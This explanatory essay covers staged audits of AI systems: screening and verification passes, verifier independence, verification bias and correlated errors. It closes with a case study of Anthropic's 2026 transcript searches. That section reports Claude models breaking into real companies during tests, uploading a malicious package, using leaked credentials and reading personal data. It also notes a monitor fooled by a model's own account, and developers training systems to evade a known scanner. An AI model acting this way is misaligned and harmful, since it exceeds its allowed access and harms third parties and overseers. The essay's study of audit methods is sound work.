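# Independent verification in staged audits of AI systems

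## What a staged audit is and what makes a verifier independent

An audit of an AI system examines whether the system and the company that built it are what the company claims, or whether they meet a standard that somebody else has set. In a staged audit, auditors begin with a screening pass, in which they use inexpensive or automated methods to look at as much material as they can get and sort it into flagged and unflagged. The verifying pass is a later, separate and closer check of what the screening pass flagged, passed or concluded. The verifier is the person, organisation or AI model that carries out this check.

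The audited party is usually the developer, the company that built the system. The auditor may be a commercial firm, a non-profit research group or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, and developers also examine themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides an auditor's work into verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or describes something about the system or the company.

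The claims vary widely in scope. An auditor might test whether a model can reliably help with a new kind of cyberattack, whether staff followed the release procedure for one product, or whether the risk from everything the company runs is low. A correct finding about a narrow claim can mislead people about a broader one. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an audit that correctly finds a flagship product well controlled but does not examine a riskier internal model with wider permissions.

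What an auditor can find also depends on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels. With black-box access, the auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including the ability to train it further. An auditor who can use only the public product is worse off than one with any of these levels of access, because the product's filters may hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may keep the number of trials too small for reliable statistics. Auditors also need documents, internal test results, interviews with staff, and enough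 time. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Much of the evidence consists of transcripts, which record a model's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs during a single run. Developers and testers often report only whether each run passed or failed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a score leaves out. For example, the score doesn't show whether a model repaired a program by working out the fix or by copying it from the project's own history, or whether a model that answered honestly first considered deceiving its evaluators.

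Their own case was a test in which models act as an airline's customer service agent. Language models read the transcripts and marked tasks where the official answer looked wrong, and the researchers then checked each question by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. When those were removed, the average share of tasks that a model completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

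Audits are done in stages because of the volume of material. A single run can go on for thousands of steps and millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and an audit may cover thousands of runs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) calls it impractical to read every transcript in a large collection. To find the ones worth reading, it recommends scanners, which are automated detectors that range from a simple word search to a language model with detailed instructions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of governments that cooperate on AI testing), likewise describes automated evaluation as particularly valuable for screening alongside periodic human review.

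Quick screening can miss cases, as Dubois and colleagues found in their own example. To learn how often models had refused to carry out security exercises, they searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but reading by hand turned up others that were worded differently.

A better scanner helps, but a sceptic can object that somebody must now check the scanner. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a stretch of text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model can competently read work it could not reliably do itself. That seems right for behaviour that shows plainly in the text. It is less reassuring for subtle behaviour, which safety audits are often meant to find and for which Dubois and colleagues report weaker results from scanners.

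### Three jobs for the verifying pass

A verifier's most familiar job is to check the items that the screening pass flagged and discard the false alarms. This is easy for rare and conspicuous events. If a scanner reports that a model deleted a database, a person can check whether it did. But checking flagged items cannot reveal a deletion that the scanner didn't report.

Finding those requires rechecking material that passed as clean. There is usually far too much to read in full, so verifiers take a sample. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on how language models can judge whether software behaves correctly, illustrates both jobs. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted 2,245 publications into relevant and irrelevant by title and abstract. Two of the review's authors then read everything the model had kept and a sample of what it had rejected, 385 publications in total.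 Neither saw the model's labels or the other's decisions. They agreed to keep 115 publications, and the model had kept all but one of these.

That is a catch rate of 99.1 per cent among the publications that people read. Nobody read the other 1,860, all of which the model had rejected. The one miss came from a sample, so the unread publications may well contain more. Still, the sample told the team something about the model's misses, which it could not have learned by checking only the publications the model kept.

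The remaining job is to test the conclusion, because the auditor may infer too much from the items even if every one was classified correctly. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three ways to check a developer's conclusion. The verifier can rerun the tests, check whether they measure what they are meant to measure, or trace the argument from the results to the safety claim. A test of knowledge about pathogens, for instance, may measure general microbiology and be a poor measure of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Scoring every answer again would not reveal that problem, and reviewing only the test's design would not reveal a bug in the code that ran it. The Forum also describes the fallacy of treating the absence of evidence as evidence of absence, which matters especially after a broad search.

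### What each stage allows an auditor to say

The stages of an audit do different work, so their outputs deserve different degrees of belief. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) makes this distinction unusually explicit. Möller ran fixed rules and language models over 56,198 pages from 84 sites to find medical, legal and editorial statements that an expert ought to review. The study used AI to examine web pages and did not audit an AI system, but the same structure applies to audits that do.

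The screening pass sent 18,215 pages to in-depth review and gave the other 37,983 a lower priority. These routing signals determine only where to look first. A language model then did the in-depth review and produced 35,998 records of candidate evidence, each concerning a passage that might need correction. Software found the quoted passage on the page for 31,347 of these records, which confirms that the words are there but not that they are wrong. A finding in the full sense requires a person to examine the quotation, its context, the official source and the counterarguments. Möller requires that step before any public claim about a page or an insurer, and makes no such claim.

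The lower-priority pages show why the labels matter. A different language model rechecked 300 of them and flagged a possible problem on 100. Möller had weighted the sample towards pages likely to hide something, so nobody can extrapolate that one-third rate to all 37,983. The 100 flags are also one model's judgements, with no human answers to check them against, so they too are only candidate evidence. Still, they show that a low priority doesn't guarantee a page is free of problems.

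### Three kinds of independence

A second check adds little if it repeats the first. Calling a verifier "independent" can mean any of three things, and a verifier can be independent in one sense without the others.

Institutional independence means that the developer does not choose, pay, direct or silence the verifier. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, gives the usual reason for this: companies that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. Brundage and colleagues hold that a company's internal audit department falls short even when it works separately from the product teams. They also point out that even if an auditor's fee does not depend on the result, the auditor may still believe that the next contract or continued access depends on a favourable report. An outside firm that a regulator picks and pays can be institutionally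 independent yet only rerun the developer's own tests on material the developer selected.

Independence of information means that the verifier gets its evidence without relying on the developer's selection or on the first pass's conclusions. The two readers in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* had this independence from the model's labels, which they could not see, but they had no institutional independence because they were checking their own study. Independence of information can also be partial. In the procedure that *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes, one AI agent writes a program and another audits it without the first agent's working context. But the auditing agent receives the checklist of features and the design plan from earlier stages, along with the original specification. If the checklist misstates a requirement, the auditor starts with the same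 error and could correct it only by using the specification.

Independence of method means that the verifier uses tools and assumptions that fail in different places from those of the first pass. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar idea in mind when it distinguishes confirming a developer's tests from applying an assessor's own, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots among the benefits of outside assessment. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated system for combining the results of published studies, has independence of method but not of institution. The system was built on OpenAI's GPT models and Claude Fable 5.1, from a different developer, audited its decisions, but the same team ran both.

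The audit in *AutoAnalysis* also shows that using a different method can help less when the verifier lacks information. The two systems agreed on 83 per cent of decisions about whether a full paper qualified. The disagreements were cases in which the auditing model could not open the paper, so they do not show which system judged better.

In practice the three kinds conflict. Insiders have the records but also an interest in the answer, while outsiders have no such interest but often lack the records. Giving outsiders more access would ease this, though developers worry about leaked trade secrets and the staff time required. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, controlled interfaces and supervised reading rooms, all familiar from other industries, can probably contain those risks. Much depends on whether developers agree, since in most cases they still decide what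 an outsider sees.

### Shared blind spots and correlated errors

A shared blind spot is a kind of problem that two checkers miss for the same reason. Möller describes one under the name "double blindness". Suppose German law changes after an insurer last edited a page and after the reviewing model's training ended. The page and the model's training data both contain the old rule, so the model finds no error. A second model with equally old training data would find none either. The remedy was to supply selected recent changes in law and medicine from outside, so that a page on one of those subjects would go to a source check even if the model found no error.

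Two checkers have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce, so if one has missed a problem, the other is more likely to have missed it too. Causes include a shared blind spot, common training data, the same written instructions, or the same gap in the records both received. People can have correlated errors too, for example when two reviewers work from the same faulty checklist. Using a different model as the verifier may not prevent correlated errors, but using a closely related one is risky, because models acting as graders sometimes favour their own outputs and those of similar models, as Dubois and colleagues note.

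This limits what agreement can prove. Möller had two models from different developers label 182 doubtful cases, and they agreed on 75.8 per cent. They would have agreed on 48.4 per cent if each had assigned its labels at random in the same proportions. They differed sharply on one label, where one model kept eight cases for review and the other kept only one of those eight. Such disagreements are useful because at least one answer must be wrong, so a person knows where to look. When the models agree, they may both be right or may have made the same mistake, and their agreement alone doesn't show which.

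## What a second pass can and cannot catch

Suppose an auditor has 1,000,000 transcripts and 100 of them are bad, meaning they contain the kind of behaviour the auditor is looking for. The screening pass catches 90 per cent of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 90 bad transcripts and 19,998 harmless ones, and leaves 979,912 unflagged, including 10 bad ones. A flag rate of about 2 per cent is realistic. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million of its own transcripts in 2026, the first scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9 per cent.

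At this point a flag means very little, because only one flagged transcript in 223 is bad. The screen correctly clears 98 per cent of the harmless transcripts, but these outnumber the bad ones by almost 10,000 to one, so the 2 per cent it wrongly flags still far outnumber the bad ones. *The First Positive*, a paper on diagnostic testing, works through a more extreme case, in which one person in 250,000 has the condition. If the test catches every case but raises a false alarm for one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9 per cent of those who test positive have the condition. Lowering the catch rate to 90 per cent reduces that figure only to 4.5 per cent.

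The verifying pass deals with this problem. If the verifier catches 90 per cent of the bad transcripts it reads and wrongly confirms 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones, that leaves 81 real findings and about 100 false ones. So 45 per cent of the confirmed findings are real, compared with 0.45 per cent of the flags, and the verifier had to read only 2 per cent of the material. A person can then read the remaining 181 transcripts closely and throw out most of the false findings.

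A second pass that checks only flagged items can remove false alarms but cannot recover problems the screen missed. Here the screen found 90 of the 100 real problems, and the verifier wrongly dismissed nine of those 90, leaving the audit with 81. Even a perfect verifier would only have kept the 90, because it never received the other ten.

This affects where an auditor should spend effort. Raising the verifier's catch rate from 90 to 99 per cent would bring the real findings to 89, and almost any further gain would have to come from the screen. Suppose the auditor loosens the screen so that it catches 95 per cent of the bad transcripts but also flags 4 per cent of the harmless ones. The original verifier then reads twice as much and confirms 85 or 86 bad transcripts, but also wrongly confirms 200 harmless ones. That is probably worthwhile if a bad transcript means that a model broke into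 somebody's computer, but not if it means that a model was slightly rude.

### Estimating how much the screen missed

A real auditor does not know that there are 100 bad transcripts or that the screen catches 90 per cent of them, and cannot work out the catch rate from the flagged transcripts alone. The screen had flagged every bad transcript that the verifier confirmed, so it appears to have caught them all.

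Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give a definitive test mainly to people who have tested positive on a cheaper one. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and 100 scans look abnormal. Of those 100 people, 75 agree to a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Another 40 people have a biopsy despite a normal scan, and five of them have cancer. The scan was abnormal for 50 of the 55 people with confirmed cancer, so it appears to catch 91 per cent of cancers.

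That figure is far too high, because three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy but only a tenth of those with normal scans did. Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction scales the biopsy results in each group up to the whole group. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so the 100 people with abnormal scans should include about 67 cases. One-eighth of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, so the 400 people with normal scans should include 50. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cases, or 57 per cent.

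Researchers often overlook verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognised verification bias in 26 per cent of them. Another review found the bias in 54 per cent of 112 studies in major medical journals.

An auditor who has checked only flagged items can report what share of the flags were real. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that this share is unbiased as long as the first test's result alone determined who had the definitive test. To estimate how many problems the screen missed, the auditor must also check a sample of the unflagged items.

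The sample should be random because the Begg and Greenes correction assumes that only the screen's result influenced which items went to the verifier. Scaling up will probably overstate the number of misses if reviewers choose unflagged transcripts that a colleague found odd, and may well understate it if they choose short ones because these are quick to read.

Even a random sample gives an unstable estimate of the catch rate when misses are rare. Cronin and Vickers vary the number of cancers among the 40 people who had a biopsy after a normal scan. With five cancers the corrected catch rate is 57 per cent, with two 77, with one 87 and with none 100. That is too much influence for one patient in a study of 500. They also point to a published study of a self-administered swab test for cervical cancer, which reported a corrected catch rate of 100 per cent. Only 122 of its 435 participants had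 the definitive examination, and one missed case among them would have cut the rate to 70 per cent.

The transcripts are an even harder case. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 of the 979,912 unflagged transcripts at random and reads them perfectly. There is a 97 per cent chance that the sample contains none of the ten missed transcripts, which would make the corrected catch rate 100 per cent. If the sample contains one, it counts as 327 missed transcripts, and the corrected catch rate drops to 22 per cent. No possible result of this sample would give an estimate near the true rate of 90 per cent.

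### What a clean sample rules out

A clean sample is more useful for limiting the number of misses than for estimating it. If a share p of the unflagged transcripts is bad, the chance of drawing n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and use it as the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate of any event that has not occurred in n cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death.

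For 3,000 clean transcripts the limit is 0.1 per cent, which allows about 980 bad transcripts among the 979,912 that were not flagged. If there were that many, the screen would have caught 90 of 1,070 bad transcripts, or 8 per cent. The screen actually missed ten. To have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them, the auditor would have to read about 254,000 transcripts, roughly a quarter of the unflagged pile.

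Greater confidence requires more failure-free tests. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, do the same calculation at 99 per cent confidence for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. To claim that the software fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, engineers must see about 4,600 demands without a failure, and to claim no more than once in 10,000, they must see about 46,000.

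These limits also assume that the reader of the sample never misses a bad transcript. If the reader catches only 90 per cent of them, the limit rises from 980 to about 1,090. If the reader and the screen both miss the same kind of problem, the clean sample provides no evidence about that problem, however many transcripts have it.

The figure of 980 is not a forecast either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper 95 per cent limits to be cautious can have the opposite effect when the number goes into a further calculation. For example, suppose that 13,000 healthy people take the test for the rare condition from *The First Positive*, and none tests positive. A cautious doctor might take the upper limit, three in 13,000, as the test's false-alarm rate. At that rate, only 1.7 per cent of people who test positive would have the condition, so the doctor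 may well dismiss a patient who is ill. An auditor who makes the same cautious assumption about a scanner could dismiss a real break-in.

The paper advises combining the sample with whatever else is known and carrying the full range of uncertainty through the calculation. That seems right, and for a screen the other evidence might include its record on similar transcripts. But a developer and its critics are unlikely to agree on how much weight that record deserves.

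Auditors can get more from a sample by drawing it unevenly. Suppose the scanner gives every transcript a score for suspicion, and eight of the ten bad transcripts it missed are among the 10,000 that scored just below the threshold. Reading those 10,000 would find all eight, while reading 10,000 drawn evenly from the whole pile would find an average of 0.1. If auditors know each transcript's chance of selection, they can still weight the results to represent the whole pile. The other two bad transcripts are among the 970,000 with low scores, and sampling on any practical scale will almost certainly not find them.

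### Mixing random audits with risk-based ones

Auditors who examine people's work also have to choose between looking where problems seem likely and looking at random. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) worry that staff at AI companies no longer understand the code and experiments that AI produces for them. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a student about a thesis. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it.

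Auditors would choose most of the work to audit at their own discretion. They might look for importance, novelty, or automated signs that no person had reviewed it. But Bodkin and colleagues want a portion of the audits to be selected at random, or by random sampling across the company's units, so that auditors can follow trends. They would normally let auditors drop a candidate after a preliminary look, but auditors must complete any audit selected at random. Otherwise, auditors could drop the random picks that looked dull, and the sample would drift back towards whatever they already found suspicious.

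The rarer failures are, the more random audits it takes to find one. If a share f of all pieces of work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 25 per cent, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. The same chance takes 44 audits at a rate of 10 per cent and 90 at 5 per cent. The calculation assumes that pieces of work fail independently, which is doubtful if one overstretched team produced several of them.

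Those numbers are small because the danger in question is a general loss of understanding, which would show up often. Seventeen audits would reveal about four failures on average, enough to show that the company has a problem but not to find most of the work that would fail. Random checks on this scale would almost certainly find none of ten bad transcripts among 979,912. Bodkin and colleagues accept that auditors have to rely more on signs of risk as failures become rarer. But these signs are themselves a screen, and they miss some failures too. Random audits are the only part of the scheme that could show that the signs are sending auditors to the wrong places, and only if those misses are fairly common.

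Random checks may also change how people behave. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models scientific reviewing as a mixture of occasional strict checks and frequent low-effort judgements. The share of claims that gets a strict check equals the reviewers' capacity divided by the work needed to check every claim strictly, up to a maximum of one. Once that work exceeds capacity, doubling the number of claims halves the share. Authors in the model divide their effort between sound work and whatever does well in low-effort judgements, and the second becomes more rewarding as strict checks become rarer. Past a certain point they put no effort into soundness, and this can happen while the reviewers' decisions still look reliable.

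The model is deliberately minimal and doesn't account for how developers respond to incentives. A developer that expects auditors to read only the transcripts a known scanner flags could train its AI system until the scanner stops flagging them, whether or not the system's behaviour has improved. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts makes this less attractive.

### When both passes search everything

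So far the second pass has covered only the transcripts the first one flagged, plus perhaps a sample of the rest. If the auditor has the resources, both passes can search all 1,000,000 transcripts, which gives the second a chance to find what the first missed. Suppose each pass misses 10 per cent of the 100 bad transcripts. If their errors are independent, 1 per cent will be missed by both, which is one bad transcript on average.

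If the errors are correlated, more escape. To see how many, let A equal 1 when the first pass misses a given bad transcript and 0 when it catches it, and define B in the same way for the second pass. Both passes miss the transcript exactly when A × B equals 1, so the chance of a joint miss is the average of A × B. This average equals the average of A times the average of B, plus the covariance of A and B, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. For a variable that equals 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is the square root of m(1 − m). Both passes have the same m, so the covariance is the correlation, ρ, times m(1 − m), and

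joint miss rate = m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both passes miss a bad transcript is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, more than five times the 0.01 expected from independent passes. When the first pass misses a bad transcript, the second also misses it 55 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if the passes were independent.

Even so, a second full search helps here, since it cuts the misses from ten to five or six. But if the auditor follows up everything that either pass flags, and the two passes raise false alarms independently, the number of harmless transcripts to check rises from 19,998 to about 39,600.

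### Why independent work does not give independent errors

Two passes may not make independent errors, even if the people or models behind them never communicate. Software engineers once tried to make critical programs such as flight controls more reliable by having separate teams write several versions to the same specification. They expected that the versions would rarely fail together. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why separate work does not guarantee independence.

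They imagine the whole population of programmers who might have written a version. For any input, its difficulty is the share of that population whose programs would fail on it. (Their own name for this is the intensity of coincident errors.) If two versions come from independent random draws, then on an input with difficulty θ both fail with probability θ². But nobody knows in advance which input will come up, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² across all inputs. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, and therefore

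chance of a joint miss = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The first term is the figure independence would give. A variance is never negative, so the true figure is at least that large, and the two are equal only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not 0.25, because they share the condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

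The same reasoning explains how the passes in the transcript example can have a correlation of 0.5 without any contact between them. Suppose about 18 of the 100 bad transcripts are subtle, that each pass independently misses 55 per cent of these, and that both passes always catch the other 82. Each pass then misses about ten transcripts, and about 5.5 are missed by both (55 per cent of 55 per cent of 18). The variance of difficulty is 0.045, the same as the covariance above.

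Two passes can miss many of the same things even when the average miss rate is low. Littlewood and colleagues construct a case in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 per cent of demands. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail on 0.00336 per cent of demands. They actually both fail on 0.37 per cent, about 110 times as many, because 99 per cent of the demands are easy for every program and nearly all the failures fall on the few hard ones. This case closely resembles an audit in which most bad behaviour is blatant and a little of it is very well hidden.

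Adding more passes helps less than one would expect, and a majority vote can make things worse. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, which assumes a certain spread of difficulty, 17 versions must vote together to match the failure rate of five independent versions. When more than half of the population would fail on an input, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. An auditor who polls a panel of models and accepts the majority's verdict has this problem with the most deceptive transcripts. The auditor can avoid it by following up anything that at least one model flags, but this produces more false alarms.

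### Choosing a different method on purpose

The result looks less bleak if the second pass uses a different method. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop in deliberately different ways. Each method now has its own difficulty for each input, and the formula becomes

chance of a joint miss = (mean difficulty for A × mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

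Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods together then do better than independent ones would.

Suppose half of the 100 bad transcripts show the problem in the model's written reasoning and the other half in its actions. Method A misses 18 per cent of the reasoning problems and 2 per cent of the action problems, and method B does the reverse, so each misses 10 per cent overall. With two separate passes, the average number of bad transcripts that both miss is 1.64 if both use method A, 1 if their misses are independent, and 0.36 if one uses A and the other uses B.

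This is the best argument for independence of method, but it doesn't justify assuming a negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues cite one experimental case of negative covariance, which they call rather contrived, and they see no way at present to justify the assumption in a real application. They expect that what is hard for one method will usually still be hard for another, only less so. They also point out that a different method may be worse. If method B missed 15 per cent of the reasoning problems and 60 per cent of the action problems, A and B would both miss 1.95 transcripts, and the auditor would do better to run method A twice.

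All these formulas give averages over possible programs or passes, and a particular pair can be much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure how often two versions fail together. Researchers have since measured this for ordinary programs and language models.

### How overlap misleads

An auditor with two complete searches may try to estimate from their overlap how much both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If a tenth of the second group carries marks, the first group was probably about a tenth of the population. With n₁ animals in the first group, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated population is n₁ × n₂ / m.

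*A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* credits Eick and colleagues with bringing capture-recapture to software inspection, where defects take the place of animals and each inspector's list takes the place of a catch. El Emam and Laitenberger studied the case of two inspectors, on which they found little earlier work. The estimated number of remaining defects can help a team decide whether to continue inspecting, as Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Comprehensive Evaluation*.

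When two independent passes each find 90 of 100 flaws, the method estimates the total correctly. The passes have 81 flaws in common and find 99 between them, and the estimate is 90 × 90 / 81 = 100. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is too low. The passes then have 85.5 flaws in common and find 94.5 between them, and the estimate is 90 × 90 / 85.5 = 94.7. This implies that only about 0.2 flaws remain unfound, when the actual number is 5.5.

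The table below gives the averages for other correlations, always with 100 flaws and passes that each find 90.

| Error correlation | Flaws both passes find | Flaws at least one finds | Estimated total | Estimated flaws left | Actual flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 80 | 100 | 101.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 81 | 99 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 83.3 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 85.5 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
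| 0.9 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 90.9 | under 0.1 | 9.1 |

As the correlation between the two passes rises, more flaws remain undetected, but the estimate of how many remain falls. Two passes that find nearly the same flaws appear to have found almost all of them, when they may have found only the ones that are easy for both to detect.

More careful arithmetic on the same lists can't reveal how many flaws both passes missed. At a correlation of 0.5, the auditor sees 85.5 flaws on both lists and 4.5 on each list alone. Two independent passes that each catch 95 per cent of 94.7 flaws would produce the same three numbers, though more than five flaws remain in the first case and almost none in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor needs flaws from a source other than the two passes, such as flaws planted beforehand or found by a quite different method.

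## Anthropic's search of its own records for break-ins

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, twice searched its own transcripts for cases in which a model had broken into real computer systems during a test. The July search missed one case, which Anthropic came across a few weeks later. Outsiders therefore know of a specific incident that a search missed and can see how the company responded, which is rare.

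### The July search

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, which it stopped running the same day. By 24 July staff had identified the three incidents that Anthropic made public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

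The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. A model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a closed network to retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access in environments that Irregular, an outside firm, had built for these tests.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have got online, and six of them contained a break-in. In four, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's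 database. In the last, an unreleased research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic had reached two of the victims by 30 July. Neither had noticed anything, so these break-ins might well have stayed unknown without the search.

Six of the 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, involved a break-in, and each of those six lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Nobody could have read the records of all the runs in a day. Anthropic used AI agents to search them, and later explained that it did so because of the volume and because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That seems defensible, since the victims had an interest in hearing early. But the company published the results of this fast screen without estimating how many incidents it might have missed.

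### The missed transcripts

In August, Anthropic staff found a set of transcripts that the July search had missed, from tests in which the models also had internet access. They were assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models and was due to review the incidents. The missed set contained a fourth incident, which dated from January, though the July account had put the earliest incidents in April. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

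An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times to give up. It also found the same way onto the internet that the research model used, and entered a third party's machine. There it found a password, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

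The miss came to light before METR had examined anything, because Anthropic had to put together a set of records for outside reviewers. This is only one case, but it suggests that an outside review can be useful before it begins. Having to hand over files gives a company a reason to check again which files exist, which it otherwise has little reason to do after finishing its own search.

Anthropic's account does not explain how the agents missed these transcripts. They may never have opened them, or they may have opened them and wrongly concluded that the models were offline. A wider search is the right remedy if the agents never opened the transcripts, but if they misjudged them, similar agents could repeat the mistake in a wider search.

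### The wider search

Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. They included all of the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and runs from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Anthropic also included the logs of subordinate agents, which models start in order to delegate work.

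The first scan looked only for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, not for wrongdoing. This is sensible, because a model must get online before it can attack an outside company, and an address is much easier to detect than bad intent. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent. Claude then reviewed all of them and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

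The new scan was clearly better in one respect, because it looked for traces of access in the transcripts regardless of what anyone believed about the tests. In July the company had searched the runs in which it believed Claude could have got online, so a mistaken belief that a test was sealed could have excluded its transcripts from the search.

The four incidents involved only seven runs, but if Claude had wrongly escalated even one harmless transcript in 10,000, it would have produced about 920 false alarms. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts Claude escalated or how many of those a person read, so outsiders can't tell how much of the final sorting Claude did.

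### What the clean result establishes

The result is fairly good evidence that there were not many blatant break-ins. If Claude models had often attacked outside companies and described the attacks plainly in their transcripts, a search on this scale would very probably have found more than four incidents.

The search is weaker evidence that there were only four incidents. It found the four known incidents again, but that is a small test of its catch rate. A search that caught only 47 per cent of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The four were also not a random selection. Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan, because earlier searches had found them, so they are probably easier to detect than any that remain.

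About 472 million transcripts went unflagged, and Anthropic reports no random sample of them. The first scan could miss, for example, a model that reached an outside system through a machine with a private address, because the transcript might contain no public address. The phrase "similar or worse severity" also does not rule out less severe cases. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a separate check of recent internal tests, in which automated monitors found that models had exploited faults in various test environments. None of these cases had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

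The four incidents also leave out some of what Claude models did in tests that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs at the UK AI Security Institute, with internet access that the institute had deliberately enabled.

Using Claude to review Claude raises a more basic doubt. In several of the incidents, the model had written at length that the systems it was attacking were part of the exercise. A reviewer that accepts this reasoning will clear the transcript, and a related model may be more likely to accept it. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, also a Claude model, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's account of its surroundings.

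The Claude reviewer in the wider search caught the Mythos 5 incident, so it could detect at least some cases of this sort. But nobody knows how it would have handled an unknown case in which the model argued more convincingly, and searching more transcripts doesn't remove a shared blind spot.

Evidence that doesn't depend on a model's own words would help more. A network log, for example, records which machines a test environment contacted, whatever the model wrote about them. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly. Comparing the logs with the transcripts would check the model's account by an independent method, but Anthropic describes both of its searches as searches of transcripts.

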